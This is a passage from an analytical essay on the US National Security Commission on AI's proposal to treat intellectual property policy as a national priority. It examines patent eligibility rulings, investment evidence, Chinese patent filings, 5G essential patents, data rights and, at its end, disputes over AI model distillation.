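# The US National Security Commission on AI's proposal to make intellectual property policy a national security priority

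## What the Commission proposed

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary federal body that advised the US President and Congress on AI and national security between 2018 and 2021. It released its final report on 1 March 2021. Chapter 12 covers intellectual property (IP), the legal rights that people and companies hold in inventions, creative works and confidential know-how. In it, the commissioners asked the President to issue an executive order that would recognize IP as a national priority and start work on a comprehensive plan for IP policy on AI and other emerging technologies. Their main reason was China. They wrote that its government uses IP policy as a tool of national strategy and that the United States had failed to do the same.

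Congress created the Commission in the defense authorization act for 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, was vice chair. The other thirteen members included the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services and senior scientists from Microsoft and Google. The Secretaries of Defense and Commerce and congressional leaders of both parties chose the members, according to *Good News for Patentees*, an article on IPWatchdog, a news site for patent lawyers.

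NSCAI's *The Final Report* presents its main conclusions and recommendations in sixteen chapters and the detailed steps in companion documents called the Blueprints for Action. The commissioners were blunter about patent law in the relevant Blueprint than in the corresponding chapter.

### Patents, secrets and standards

A patent gives an inventor the right, for a limited time, to stop others from using an invention. In return, the inventor must publish how it works. If a chip designer patents a circuit that runs neural networks on half the usual power, rivals can read the design but need a license to build it.

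A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner keeps it secret. An AI company can sue an employee who takes its unpublished training methods to a competitor, but not a competitor who develops the same methods independently. In Chapter 12 of the NSCAI's report, *Intellectual Property*, the commissioners preferred patents because published patents, unlike trade secrets, add to what other engineers know.

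Section 101 of the US Patent Act determines which kinds of inventions are eligible for a patent, whether or not they are new. The statute lists processes, machines, manufactures and compositions of matter, but the courts exclude abstract ideas and laws of nature, and software and medical tests are often close to those exclusions. In 2017, for example, a federal court in California denied protection to a method of predictive analytics in a suit between two software firms, PurePredictive and H2O.AI. The Commission cited that ruling and five others, four of them about diagnostics or DNA, to show that courts had excluded important inventions from patent protection since 2010. It argued that inventors who doubt a patent will survive in court tend to choose secrecy, which slows the growth of public knowledge.

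An eligible invention must still be new, and examiners judge newness against the prior art, which is everything already known anywhere in the world. Once a laboratory in Shenzhen has published a Chinese-language patent application for a method of training robot arms, a US company can no longer patent that method, even if nobody at the company has read the application. NSCAI feared the volume of Chinese filings because even poor applications count as prior art, which would give US examiners more to search and make it harder for US inventors to show that their inventions are new.

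A standard-essential patent (SEP) covers technology that anyone following a technical standard, such as 5G, has to use. If a future standard for compressing video with neural networks depended on one company's patented method, every phone maker that adopted the standard would need a license from that company. Standards bodies ask patent owners to declare which of their patents may be essential, but whether a patent is essential is settled later, in license negotiations or in court. Companies can therefore declare too many. The Commission wrote that Chinese companies were doing this in 5G, which made China look like the winner of the 5G race and might leave US companies owing billions in royalties.

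### The order, step by step

The President would first issue an executive order, a written instruction to the executive branch that needs no vote in Congress. The order would recognize IP as a national priority, require the comprehensive plan and put the Vice President in charge of the effort.

The Secretary of Commerce would draft the plan with the director of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), which is part of the Commerce Department. They would propose both steps that the executive branch can take alone, such as new guidance for patent examiners, and changes that only Congress can make. An assessment of ten "IP considerations" would accompany the plan. Other departments and the US Copyright Office would support the work.

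The Vice President would then judge which proposals belonged in the government's strategies for national security, the economy and technology competitiveness. After that, the work would return to Commerce, which the order would empower to "facilitate implementation". This power would be modest, because a Secretary of Commerce can direct the USPTO but has no authority over other departments, Congress or the courts.

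NSCAI wanted the Vice President to do this as chair of a Technology Competitiveness Council, a White House body that did not yet exist. If that was not possible, an interagency task force could do it instead. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021), the Blueprint for Chapter 9, contains a complete draft order to establish the Council. The draft names sixteen members, including the Vice President, the heads of seven departments (among them State, Defense, Commerce and Justice), the US Trade Representative, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the President's advisers on security, science and the economy. A new Assistant to the President for Technology Competitiveness would run the staff. The Council would send the President a National Technology Strategy within a year and every year after that, and would work with the budget office to align departments' spending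 with the strategy.

IP is almost absent from this design. The draft order lists nine elements for the yearly strategy, from export controls to talent programs, and none of them mentions IP. The director of the USPTO has no seat on the Council, although the Vice President could add one. Elsewhere, the same Blueprint lists IP as a possible topic for technology talks with China. The Council's duty to deal with IP would therefore have come from the separate order in Chapter 12. Even then, the Council would mainly have coordinated the departments rather than directed them, because the draft leaves their existing lines of authority unchanged.

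### The ten considerations

The ten questions for Commerce appear in the last endnote of the chapter, in a list that the Commission called non-exhaustive:

1. **Patent eligibility:** which AI and biotechnology inventions a patent can cover.
2. **China's "winning" narrative:** how to answer the claim that patent counts show who leads in AI.
3. **Chinese filings:** what their volume does to USPTO examination and to US inventors.
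4. **Contracts:** which IP terms keep companies out of partnerships with the government or with foreign collaborators.
5. **Data:** whether those who build data sets need legal protection for them.
6. **Theft:** how to combat hacking, espionage and illicit technology transfer.
7. **AI inventorship:** who counts as the inventor when an AI system does much of the inventing.
8. **Global alignment:** how closely US IP rules should match those of other countries.
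9. **Democratizing innovation:** how to bring more people into inventing and into the IP system.
10. **Standard-essential patents:** how companies declare them and how anybody checks the declarations.

The Commission was more certain about some of these than others. It wrote that courts had "severely restricted" what inventors can protect through their rulings on eligibility, but only that the lack of explicit legal protection for data "may" hinder innovation. It added an endnote to the point about data, on a public consultation that the USPTO had reported in October 2020. The respondents had split almost evenly over whether AI inventions called for new IP rights, and most of those who wanted new rights wanted them for data.

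Inventorship has since become more pressing than its place in the list suggests. US law accepts only human inventors, so an invention that an AI system devised largely alone may have no owner. Elluru (2023), in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Ms. Rama Elluru*, told the Senate that making AI-generated inventions patentable was critical, partly because patents are often all a small company has to bargain with. Elluru is a former USPTO patent judge who now advises the Special Competitive Studies Project, the nonprofit that Schmidt founded to carry on the Commission's work.

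The chapter is overwhelmingly about patents and has no separate item on copyright. It mentions the Copyright Office only in an endnote, as one of the agencies that should help the Department of Commerce.

### How far the proposal went

As written, Chapter 12 is a request for assessments and a plan. The commissioners did not say in that chapter which laws Congress should pass, and they set no date for the plan. They wanted new IP policies "as needed" and left the Department of Commerce to determine which ones were needed.

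The Blueprint for Chapter 12 takes a less clear position on eligibility. In a passage that IPWatchdog reproduced at length, it again gives a mild instruction, that the Secretary of Commerce should "assess and articulate" how eligibility law affects innovation, to inform reform efforts in Congress and the agencies. But a paragraph later it says that legislation "appears to be the only practical means" of reform. The Commission reached this judgment by ruling out the alternatives. The Supreme Court had shown no wish to revisit its decisions. The USPTO had issued guidance in January 2019 that made its examiners more predictable, but the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that the guidance does not bind it. An inventor could therefore win a patent under the guidance and lose it in court. That left Congress, where an attempt to amend the statute had failed in 2019.

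The Commission had already answered the assessment's main question, calling the legal uncertainty "pervasive" and writing that it had affected investment in AI. It said nobody had yet expressed a national security point of view in the debate, and the assessment was most likely meant to supply one. The Congressional Research Service's *Patent-Eligible Subject Matter Reform* notes that eligibility rules affect consumer costs and public access to technology as well as the incentive to invent. The Commission did not discuss those costs in its eligibility passage.

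Early readers described the proposal differently. IPWatchdog's contributor emphasized a bipartisan call for legislation. China IPR's *NSCAI Report Released* (2021), a blog post from the day after the report's publication, gave more weight to coordination between agencies and to the role of the USPTO. David Kappos, a former director of the USPTO, wrote in the New York Law Journal's *US Intellectual Property Is Critical to National Security* that Commerce would recommend reforms and that public deliberation with industry and academia would be critical. Kappos's description is closest to what the Commission formally requested. The report also contains the call for legislation, but as the Commission's view that legislation is the only route that would work.

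The Commission recommended recognizing IP as a "national priority", while a graphic at the start of the chapter calls IP policy a "National Security Priority". Neither phrase has a fixed legal effect. The proposed order's force would have come from the tasks it gave to named officials.

### Three meanings of IP as national security

The Commission meant three quite different things by calling IP a matter of national security.

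One aim was to guard American know-how from theft. NSCAI accused China of stealing protected technology "pervasively", through hacking, espionage, blackmail and illicit transfers, but this was the last and shortest of the six points in its diagnosis. NSCAI dealt with most defenses against theft elsewhere. Its *Technology Protection* (2021), the Blueprint for Chapter 14, proposed a separate executive order with principles for protecting technologies that have both civilian and military uses.

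Intellectual property policy can also serve national security by rewarding invention at home. Preventing theft does not help a start-up that cannot raise money because investors doubt its patents. On this view, a court ruling on patent eligibility can hurt the country, as theft does. However, *Securing Patent Law* (Duan, 2023), an essay on China, centers on the fact that foreign rivals can also obtain US patents and assert them against US firms. A change that strengthens US patents therefore strengthens rivals' US patents too.

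The last is coordination, which means making sure that whoever sets IP policy considers the country's wider strategy. This concerns who decides, and a person could favor it while thinking that US patents are already too strong.

The Commission wrote that most of the government's coordinated IP work went into enforcement and preventing theft, and that no agency or interagency body had the power "to both develop and execute" IP policies that fit national strategy. It called the result an "IP policy void".

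"Void" is too strong, because the government already had a Joint Strategic Plan on IP for 2020 to 2023. The White House's *Administration Issues Joint Strategic Plan Intellectual Property* presented it as a government-wide approach that covered IP policy for innovation as well as enforcement. Still, the plan came from the Intellectual Property Enforcement Coordinator, an office whose title supports the Commission's point about emphasis. The existence of a plan also does not refute the narrower complaint that nobody could both make such policy and carry it out.

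In an interview for IPWatchdog's *The AI Arms Race Runs Through the Patent System* (2026), Elluru still argued that IP policy should be as strategic as foreign and defense policy.

### The four premises

The case for the order comes down to four premises.

1. **Legal rights in inventions and data drive AI innovation, and US courts have weakened them.** This is partly a claim about economics and partly one about law. Courts could have narrowed patents without slowing AI down.
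2. **China gains from the gap.** The Commission pointed to Chinese patent filings, which had overtaken American ones, to standard-essential patents and to theft. The harm from each would work differently, and theft would continue even if US patent law were perfect.
3. **No US body joins IP policy to national strategy.** The Joint Strategic Plan counts against the broad form of this premise, but much less against the claim that no body had the power to both make and execute such policy.
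4. **A presidential order would mend that.** The Commission assumed this more than it argued for it. A President can tell officials to coordinate, but by the Commission's own reasoning the repair of eligibility law would still have to come from Congress.

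## Would stronger patent and data rights speed up American AI?

The Commission's first premise is that US courts, starting in 2010, narrowed what inventors could patent, and that this led inventors to turn to secrecy and investors to move their money to fields that depend less on patents. The Commission conceded that the effects "might not be immediate" but called the long-term ones concerning. The narrowing is well documented, but the evidence that it changed what inventors and investors did is much stronger in medicine than in AI.

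### The Alice test

The Supreme Court did the narrowing in four decisions between 2010 and 2014. The last, Alice v. CLS Bank, concerned a computerized method of protecting each party to a financial trade from the risk that the other fails to pay. The Court held that using a go-between for this was an abstract idea, and that running it on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable. Judges now ask two questions about a patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what its owner controls:

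1. Is the claim directed to a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea? If not, it is eligible.
2. If it is, does the rest of the claim add an "inventive concept", meaning something beyond conventional steps and equipment? Only then is it eligible.

PurePredictive v. H2O.ai, one of the rulings the Commission cited, shows how an AI patent can fail. The patent covered a way of predicting future events from data about past ones. Software generated candidate algorithms more or less at random, tested them and chose which to use on each part of the data. PurePredictive stressed that the process needed little or no help from an expert.

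Judge William Orrick's *Order Granting H20.AI, Inc.’s Motion to Dismiss* (2017) ended the suit before trial. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, at step one of the patent-eligibility test the judge relied on the patent's description of a "brute force, trial-and-error approach" that would work in any field. He therefore treated the claim as covering predictive analytics in general, and the process as "merely the running of data through a machine". To survive step two, the claim would have needed something like a specific new technique for generating the algorithms. The Federal Circuit affirmed in November 2018 under Rule 36, according to Unified Patents' *PurePredictive Inc v. H2O.AI Inc*. That rule lets the court affirm without writing an opinion, so the affirmance gave other inventors no guidance on which claims would be eligible.

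The defendant, H2O, was also an AI company. Its platform had users in thousands of organizations, and the patent threatened it, according to *Client H2O Secures Important Federal Circuit Win in Clash Over AI Technology* (2018), a notice from H2O's law firm, Orrick, which shares the judge's name. A win for PurePredictive would have strengthened one American AI company by letting it charge or block another. It is hard to say whether the country would have gained, and the Commission did not address that question.

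### Where the courts stand

The Federal Circuit issued its first precedential ruling on machine learning in April 2025, in Recentive Analytics v. Fox. Recentive had patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and create "network maps", which determine what a broadcaster shows where. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the trial court held that producing schedules and maps with known mathematical techniques was an abstract idea, and that the patents added only generic machine learning on conventional computers. The Federal Circuit agreed. Recentive had pointed out that its models were trained repeatedly and updated their results as new data came in, but the judges considered both features inherent to machine learning.

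The court still allowed for some AI patents, writing that machine learning "may lead to patent-eligible improvements in technology" (quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, 2025). Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025) describes the holding as ruling out patents on using generic techniques in a particular setting without a specific method of improving them. So a company can still patent a better way to train neural networks, but probably not the application of an existing network to radar images or crop disease, even if it is the first to do so and the result is useful.

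In its request for a rehearing, Recentive argued that the court had wrongly mixed tests of novelty and obviousness into the test of eligibility, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025). That is a fair complaint. If applying a known model to a new problem is obvious, an examiner can reject the patent for obviousness, while a use that nobody would have thought of could pass that test. Recentive Analytics' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) then asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. The Court refused on 8 December 2025, according to its docket, *Recentive Analytics, Inc., Petitioner v. Fox Corp., et al* (2025). The refusal set no precedent, but it left the ruling in place.

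The Federal Circuit has since gone further in the same direction. *Federal Circuit Finds Another AI Patent Directed At Abstract Concepts* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the court held another machine-learning patent abstract, in a suit against Amazon. In July it ruled against Dental Monitoring, which had patented software that examines patients' photos of their teeth to assess how well an orthodontic aligner fits. One claim required training on more than 1,000 labeled dental images. The judges called that a conventional part of machine learning, and the patents listed well-known neural networks that could be used, including some made by Google and Microsoft. Sterne Kessler, a patent law firm, notes that the decision is nonprecedential, so it doesn't bind later panels.

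Some software patents survive. Sterne Kessler's counterexample is McRO v. Bandai (2016), in which the Federal Circuit upheld claims on automatic lip-synchronization for animated characters. The claims set out particular rules for timing the mouth movements, whereas human animators had relied on judgment. Two weeks after the Dental Monitoring decision, the court partly reversed an ineligibility ruling on four patents and revived a suit against Amazon (Esfandiari 2026, *CAFC Partially Reverses Ineligibility Ruling on Digital Picture Frame Patents*). The Supreme Court still shows no interest in the subject, and on 16 November 2026 it denied two more eligibility petitions on computer-related inventions (Brachmann 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*).

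The Commission was therefore right that the courts had narrowed patent eligibility, and the law is stricter for applied AI now than when it wrote its report. Its complaint about uncertainty is weaker now, because the rule in Recentive, though it may be a bad one, is simple enough for a start-up's lawyer to explain briefly.

### Where the money went

The Commission relied on Schultz (2020), *The Importance of an Effective and Reliable Patent System to Investment*, for its claim that investment had already moved. Mark Schultz is a law professor at the University of Akron. The Alliance of U.S. Startups and Inventors for Jobs, a group of inventors, start-ups and venture capitalists that campaigns for stronger patents, funded and published the research. Schultz states that the views are solely his own.

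Schultz sorted US venture capital deals from 2004 to 2017 by industry, using the commercial database PitchBook. Manufacturing industries that the USPTO classes as patent-intensive, such as drugs, medical devices and semiconductors, received just over 50 percent of the money in 2004 and about 28 percent in 2017. Chip start-ups raised about $1 billion less in total in 2013–2017 than in 2004–2008.

These figures do not show much about AI, for several reasons.

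- **Total investment grew.** Venture funding roughly quadrupled over the period, so the patent-intensive industries still received about twice as many dollars at the end as at the start.
- **The timing is off.** Their share had already fallen to 31 percent in 2013, the year before Alice. Schultz blames a whole series of changes, including a 2006 ruling that made injunctions harder to get and a 2011 statute that made patents easier to challenge.
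- **The money went to software.** Software's share of venture dollars rose from 24.5 percent to 36.5 percent. Alice hit software patents especially hard, and most AI start-ups sell software. If narrow eligibility drove investors away, software should have been among the losers.

Schultz responds to the last point by saying that software companies depend less on patents. That may well be true, but it defends the study in a way that weakens the Commission's argument about AI. Schultz also grants that correlation does not prove causation, but says that the objection "pales" beside the rest of the evidence.

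The best of that other evidence is a survey of 475 venture capital and private equity investors by David Taylor, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, which Schultz summarizes. Of these investors, 62 percent said their firms were less likely to invest in a company if its technology could not be patented. But the answers differed sharply by industry. Asked what they would do if patents were eliminated in a field, 77 percent said they would cut investment in biotechnology and 79 percent in medical devices, while 80 percent said they would cut investment in software and the internet only slightly or not at all. The answers are hypothetical, but they come from the people who make the investment decisions, and they suggest that patents matter less to investment in AI than in biotechnology or medical devices. The five people Schultz interviewed at length all worked in the life sciences.

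### Rejections at the patent office

Former USPTO director David Kappos wrote in *National Security Consequences of U.S. Patent (In)eligibility* (2019) that examiners rejected 88 percent of applications in one area of AI in 2018 because of the narrowed rules, four times the 2014 rate. He put the rate in another area at 51 percent, a ninefold increase in a single year.

Kappos did not name the two areas, give the number of applications or say how he had picked them. He attributed part of the ninefold rise to growth in AI applications. More applications would not by themselves raise the percentage that examiners reject, so the figure may be a count of rejections, not a rate. Rejected applicants can also rewrite their claims and try again, and many eventually get a patent.

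*Adjusting to Alice* (2020), a study by the USPTO's own economists, took a broader view, tracking examiners' first decisions in the technologies that the ruling affected. In the 18 months after Alice, the likelihood of an eligibility rejection rose by 31 percent. In the year after the USPTO issued its January 2019 guidance, that likelihood fell by 25 percent, and variation between examiners, the study's measure of uncertainty, fell by 44 percent. Kappos's figures come from the year just before that improvement. The guidance reversed much of the ruling's effect on examination, though it could not help patent owners in court.

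Four days after the Commission released its report, Senators Thom Tillis, Mazie Hirono, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons asked the USPTO to collect evidence on how patent eligibility law was affecting investment and innovation in technologies including AI. The USPTO received more than 140 comments and published its summary in June 2022. Life-science companies mostly wanted change, while many large technology companies and public-interest groups defended the Alice test as a cheap way to get rid of bad patents. Nearly all commenters wanted the law to be clear and predictable. The report summarized opinions but did not measure investment, so it could not settle the senators' question.

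### Would AI have grown faster?

American AI boomed under the existing rules, which is the plainest objection to the premise that they hold it back. Elluru, who supports the Commission's proposal, told the Senate in 2023 that the United States was still at the forefront of new algorithms and architectures, and gave ChatGPT and the transformer as examples. The transformer is the neural-network design behind today's chatbots. Google's researchers published it in a 2017 paper, and engineers everywhere learned the design from that paper. The USPTO granted Google a patent on the transformer in 2019, five years after Alice.

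AI companies also have reasons to prefer secrecy that have little to do with the courts. A company can sell access to a model over the internet while keeping its trained parameters and training methods secret. To patent a method, it would have to publish it, usually long before the patent issued, and it would struggle to detect a rival using the same method inside a private data center. By the time the patent issued, both companies might have moved on to something else. Schultz notes that lawyers usually advise software companies to rely on copyright, trade secrets, reputation or a subscription model instead of patents. The Commission's endnote on secrecy cites an introductory web page about patents and an article about COVID-19 treatments, neither of which is evidence about AI companies.

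Critics add that broad software patents can do harm. *Saved by Alice*, a collection by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, tells the stories of small businesses that escaped patent suits thanks to the ruling. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, similarly argues that a young company facing a weak patent may have to settle, even if it would win at trial, because it can't afford one. The Alice test lets a judge end a case early, as happened when PurePredictive and Recentive brought their suits. Wider eligibility would give start-ups more patents to show investors, but it would also expose them to more lawsuits from companies that already own thousands. Some of those companies would be Chinese, as Duan pointed out.

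Supporters reply that the boom might have been even larger with stronger rights. They also have good evidence that patents help the start-ups that get them. One study that Schultz cites, by Joan Farre-Mensa and colleagues, compared applicants who happened to get lenient examiners with those who got strict ones, which is close to a random experiment. Start-ups that won a first patent had 55 percent higher employment growth and 80 percent higher sales growth five years later. Kenneth Braithwaite and Andrei Iancu, two former Trump administration officials, wrote in Fortune (2025) that start-ups with patents raise almost 75 percent more per venture deal than those without. The funding figure is weaker evidence, because promising companies are more likely both to have patents and to attract money. The growth figures are for individual companies, and some of a winner's extra sales may have come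 from competitors that the patent kept out.

Supporters have their best case in applied AI. *Former Trump official* (Peter, 2026), an article by a former deputy director of the USPTO, focuses on companies that build AI into factories, power grids and defense systems. These companies need outside capital for years, and their investors want to know whether a patent will survive a challenge. Recentive also hurts these companies most. Secrecy may also become harder to maintain. *2025 AI IP Year in Review* (Hopfinger, Kenton et al., 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act makes developers document their data and system designs, which weakens trade secrets and makes patents more attractive.

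The argument is plausible, but Peter gives no figures for how much investment applied AI has lost. On the evidence so far, wider eligibility would probably help medical diagnostics and might help some companies that use AI in physical products. There is little reason to expect it to speed up work on the most capable models.

### Rights in data

Under US law, copyright can protect an original selection or arrangement of facts but not the facts themselves. A company that spends millions labeling sensor readings must rely on secrecy and contracts to protect them, and if the data leak, it may have no claim against a stranger who uses them. The Commission reasoned that this could discourage companies from building data sets and from sharing them with the government or with partners in allied countries. A legal right to the data might make owners more willing to license what they now keep secret.

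The consultation that the Commission cited offers only modest support. The USPTO received 99 comments on patents and 98 on other kinds of IP, all from self-selected respondents. As the Commission reported, they disagreed about whether new kinds of rights would help. But its endnote left out the USPTO's statements that a majority, across all IP topics, thought existing law was "calibrated correctly" for AI, and that many expected contract law to fill any gaps.

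Europe has tried something similar. Since 1996, the European Union has given database makers a special right against copying, but when the European Commission evaluated the right in 2005, it could not show that it had increased database production. That evaluation predates modern machine learning, so the result may not apply to AI, but anyone who proposes an American version should explain why it would do better.

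Data rights would most benefit the companies with the most data. A newcomer that now pays only the cost of collecting public facts might have to buy a license from an established rival. Elluru, who wants the government to study data rights, raised with the Senate the question of whether they would give some companies an unfair advantage "by concentrating access". The answer would depend on how long the rights lasted and what they covered, neither of which she specified.

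### National security as a reason for weaker rights

The Commission had said that weak IP rights would help China, but in 2025 AI companies argued that strong rights would do so. In March, OpenAI told the White House that letting AI developers learn from copyrighted material was "a matter of national security". It argued that Chinese developers would train on whatever they could find, and that American developers would lose the race if they had to get permission for every book and article.

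The two positions can be reconciled, because AI companies own the patents on their inventions but mostly have to pay for copyrighted training material. But the conflict shows that a government cannot work out from "national security" how strong IP rights should be. Authors and publishers can reply with the Commission's own argument that people produce less when others may use their work for free, and add that future models will need new writing to learn from.

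The legal dispute is about fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In the USPTO's 2020 consultation, most commenters thought the doctrine was flexible enough to handle AI. The first rulings came in 2025 and were mixed. In February, a federal judge rejected the fair use defense of Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. In June, the judge in Bartz v. Anthropic held that training a chatbot on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Meta won a similar case, Kadrey v. Meta, the same week, largely because the plaintiffs offered little evidence of harm to their book sales. The judge warned that better evidence could change the result.

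No federal appeals court had decided by the end of 2025 whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. Under the fair use statute, judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. National security is not one of these factors, so AI companies have more to gain by raising it with Congress and the President than in court.

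## Do Chinese patents and technology theft threaten the United States?

The Commission complained that Chinese applicants were filing far more patent applications than Americans, that these applications were filling up the prior art, that Chinese companies were declaring too many patents essential to 5G, and that China was stealing American technology. Chinese filings have risen, and there is strong evidence that Chinese companies have copied abilities from American AI models on a large scale. But patent counts are a poor guide to who leads in AI, the Commission gave no figures for the harm from prior art or 5G royalties, and stronger US patents would do little to stop the copying.

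### Counting patents

China's patent office, the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), received 241,000 applications for invention patents in 2009 and 1.4 million in 2019, an almost sixfold increase, according to NSCAI. Applications to the USPTO rose 36 percent over the same period, from 456,000 to 621,000. The USPTO received 1.9 times as many applications as CNIPA in 2009, but by 2019 CNIPA received 2.25 times as many as the USPTO. The commissioners wrote that CNIPA received about three times as many in 2019, which their own figures do not support.

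The claim has since come true. In 2024, CNIPA received 1.8 million applications and the USPTO received 603,194, according to *Patents highlights* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. For 2025, Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026) gives 1.9 million applications from China and 489,766 from the United States. The 2025 totals count applications by the applicant's home country rather than by the office that received them, which makes the gap look wider.

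Chinese governments paid for part of the growth in patents. The Commission listed subsidies for filing, rewards for granted patents, provincial and city quotas, and preference in government purchasing for companies with Chinese IP. These incentives reward the number of patents, regardless of what the inventions are worth. *Foreign Threats to American Innovation and Economic Leadership* (Cohen, 2025), Senate testimony by a specialist in Chinese IP law, cites an analysis of the battery maker CATL that found one inventor named on almost 1,400 patents granted in 2023, or nearly four a day.

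Applicants usually pay for patent protection abroad when they expect an invention to make money there. Only 6.9 percent of Chinese applications in 2024 went to foreign offices, against 46 percent of American ones, and US applicants filed almost twice as many abroad (231,536 to 123,714). This comparison is a little unfair to China, whose home market is big enough that a good invention may not need foreign protection. Chinese filings abroad have also grown 3.6-fold in a decade. China narrowly led the United States in international applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty in 2019, by 58,990 to 57,840, and its lead had grown to 73,718 to 52,617 by 2025, according to WIPO.

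For AI alone, China's lead is larger. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* credits China with 74.2 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States with 12.1 percent, down from 42.8 percent in 2015. Yet American patents received 52 percent of citations to AI patents granted since 2010, and Chinese patents received 30 percent. About 44 percent of Chinese AI patents had never been cited, compared with 19 percent of American ones. These figures are only a rough measure of quality, because citation habits differ between countries and inventors tend to cite their compatriots.

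It would be a mistake to dismiss China's AI patents. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to recognize AI patents and measured how much a company's share price moved when it received one. Investors in both countries valued AI patents more highly than other patents, which is evidence against the view that most of China's AI patents only inflate its patent count. However, the test covers only publicly traded companies, and the average patent was worth more in the United States.

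The same study found that Chinese AI inventors draw on American work more than Americans draw on theirs. Stanford HAI found nearly the opposite, that US filings often cite Chinese patents and Chinese filings seldom cite American ones. Different methods may explain part of this disagreement, since the raw number of citations to Chinese patents rises with the number of Chinese patents. Patent counts also depend on how researchers define AI. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study by Fang and colleagues, reports 183,302 Chinese AI patents for 2023, while Stanford HAI counted about 98,000 for 2024.

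Patent totals are a poor measure of who is ahead, and generative AI is the clearest example. According to WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, China published over 43,000 generative-AI inventions in 2024 and 2025, about three-quarters of the world total. However, the largest single owner is SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, with 2,985 inventions, nearly all of which it filed in 2023. OpenAI had 35 patent filings in late 2025.

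The Commission knew that patent counts were weak evidence. It mentioned "quality concerns" about Chinese patents and claimed only that China had created a "narrative" of winning the race in AI. It worried that other countries would believe this narrative and buy Chinese technology. That could happen, but a government choosing a 5G supplier also considers price, performance and security, and the Commission did not show that patent counts had influenced any such decision. If the problem is a misleading statistic, the USPTO could publish better ones every year without any change to patent law.

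### The flood of prior art

The Commission feared that Chinese filings would slow US examiners and defeat American applications. This concern applies even if the patents are of low quality, because it rests on the volume of filings, and more than a million new Chinese documents appear each year.

Stanford HAI's count of citations shows that Chinese documents come up in American patent examination, but it is unclear whether they have done damage. The Commission supported its prediction with a law review article and an IPWatchdog commentary, and gave no count of lost applications. American inventors waited an average of 26.2 months for a patent in early 2025, according to Cohen, but staffing and the existing backlog also affect the wait. A direct test would be to count how often examiners reject American applications because of Chinese-language documents, and how often the applicants still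 get patents by narrowing their claims.

Even if there were many such rejections, not all of them would be losses, because refusing an American patent is correct when a Chinese engineer really did publish the idea first. American companies also gain something from the many Chinese applications. A patent has force only in the country that grants it, and WIPO found that applicants file for 96.7 percent of Chinese inventions at just one office, usually CNIPA. An American company can read those applications and use the methods in the United States without paying anybody, unless another US patent covers them.

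The real risk comes from vague or speculative patent applications. A Chinese company with a quota to meet might describe dozens of uses for a neural network it has never built, and an examiner might then find a working American version obvious based on that description. Better translation and search tools will help find such documents, but examiners will still have to judge how much each one discloses.

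### Essential patents in 5G

The Commission counted 5,708 Chinese patents declared essential to 5G and 2,163 American ones. The Chinese total covers only Huawei (3,147) and ZTE (2,561), and the American total covers only Qualcomm (1,293) and Intel (870). The figures date from February 2020 and count applications, many of which had not yet been granted.

These numbers are weak evidence of who owns the technology in 5G, because the companies declare the patents themselves. A company that declares a doubtful patent gets a bigger portfolio to bargain with and runs little risk. American companies have the same incentive, so a Chinese lead of 2.6 to 1 could reflect more inventions, looser declarations or both. Engineers would have to compare a sample of the patents with the text of the standard to separate the two explanations.

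The Commission's fear of "billions in royalties" is also hard to reconcile with its complaint about over-declaration. If many of the Chinese patents are not essential, American companies can build 5G equipment without using them and owe no royalties on them. The danger arises when nobody checks whether the patents are essential. In an endnote, the Commission quoted a warning from the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that judges or regulators who rely on simple patent counts could overpay the owners of weak patents. A technically competent court would remove much of that danger. The Commission did not say how much American companies were already paying in royalties.

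Cohen describes a different problem, in which Americans are the ones seeking royalties. Chinese courts have set worldwide royalty rates for standard-essential patents below those in other jurisdictions, often after the foreign party objected that they had no authority to do so. Low rates help Chinese phone makers and hurt companies like Qualcomm that rely partly on licensing income. If the courts applied these rates evenly, they would also limit what Huawei could charge, but Cohen suspects discrimination. Wider patent eligibility in the United States would not change the rates Chinese courts set.

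### Theft and distillation

The Commission mainly had spying and hacking in mind when it wrote about theft, but in 2026 the main dispute has been about distillation, which means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. It never sees the stronger model's code or trained parameters.

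In February, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) attributes 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model but praised "legitimate" distillation as vital to open AI development, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the original three. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing.

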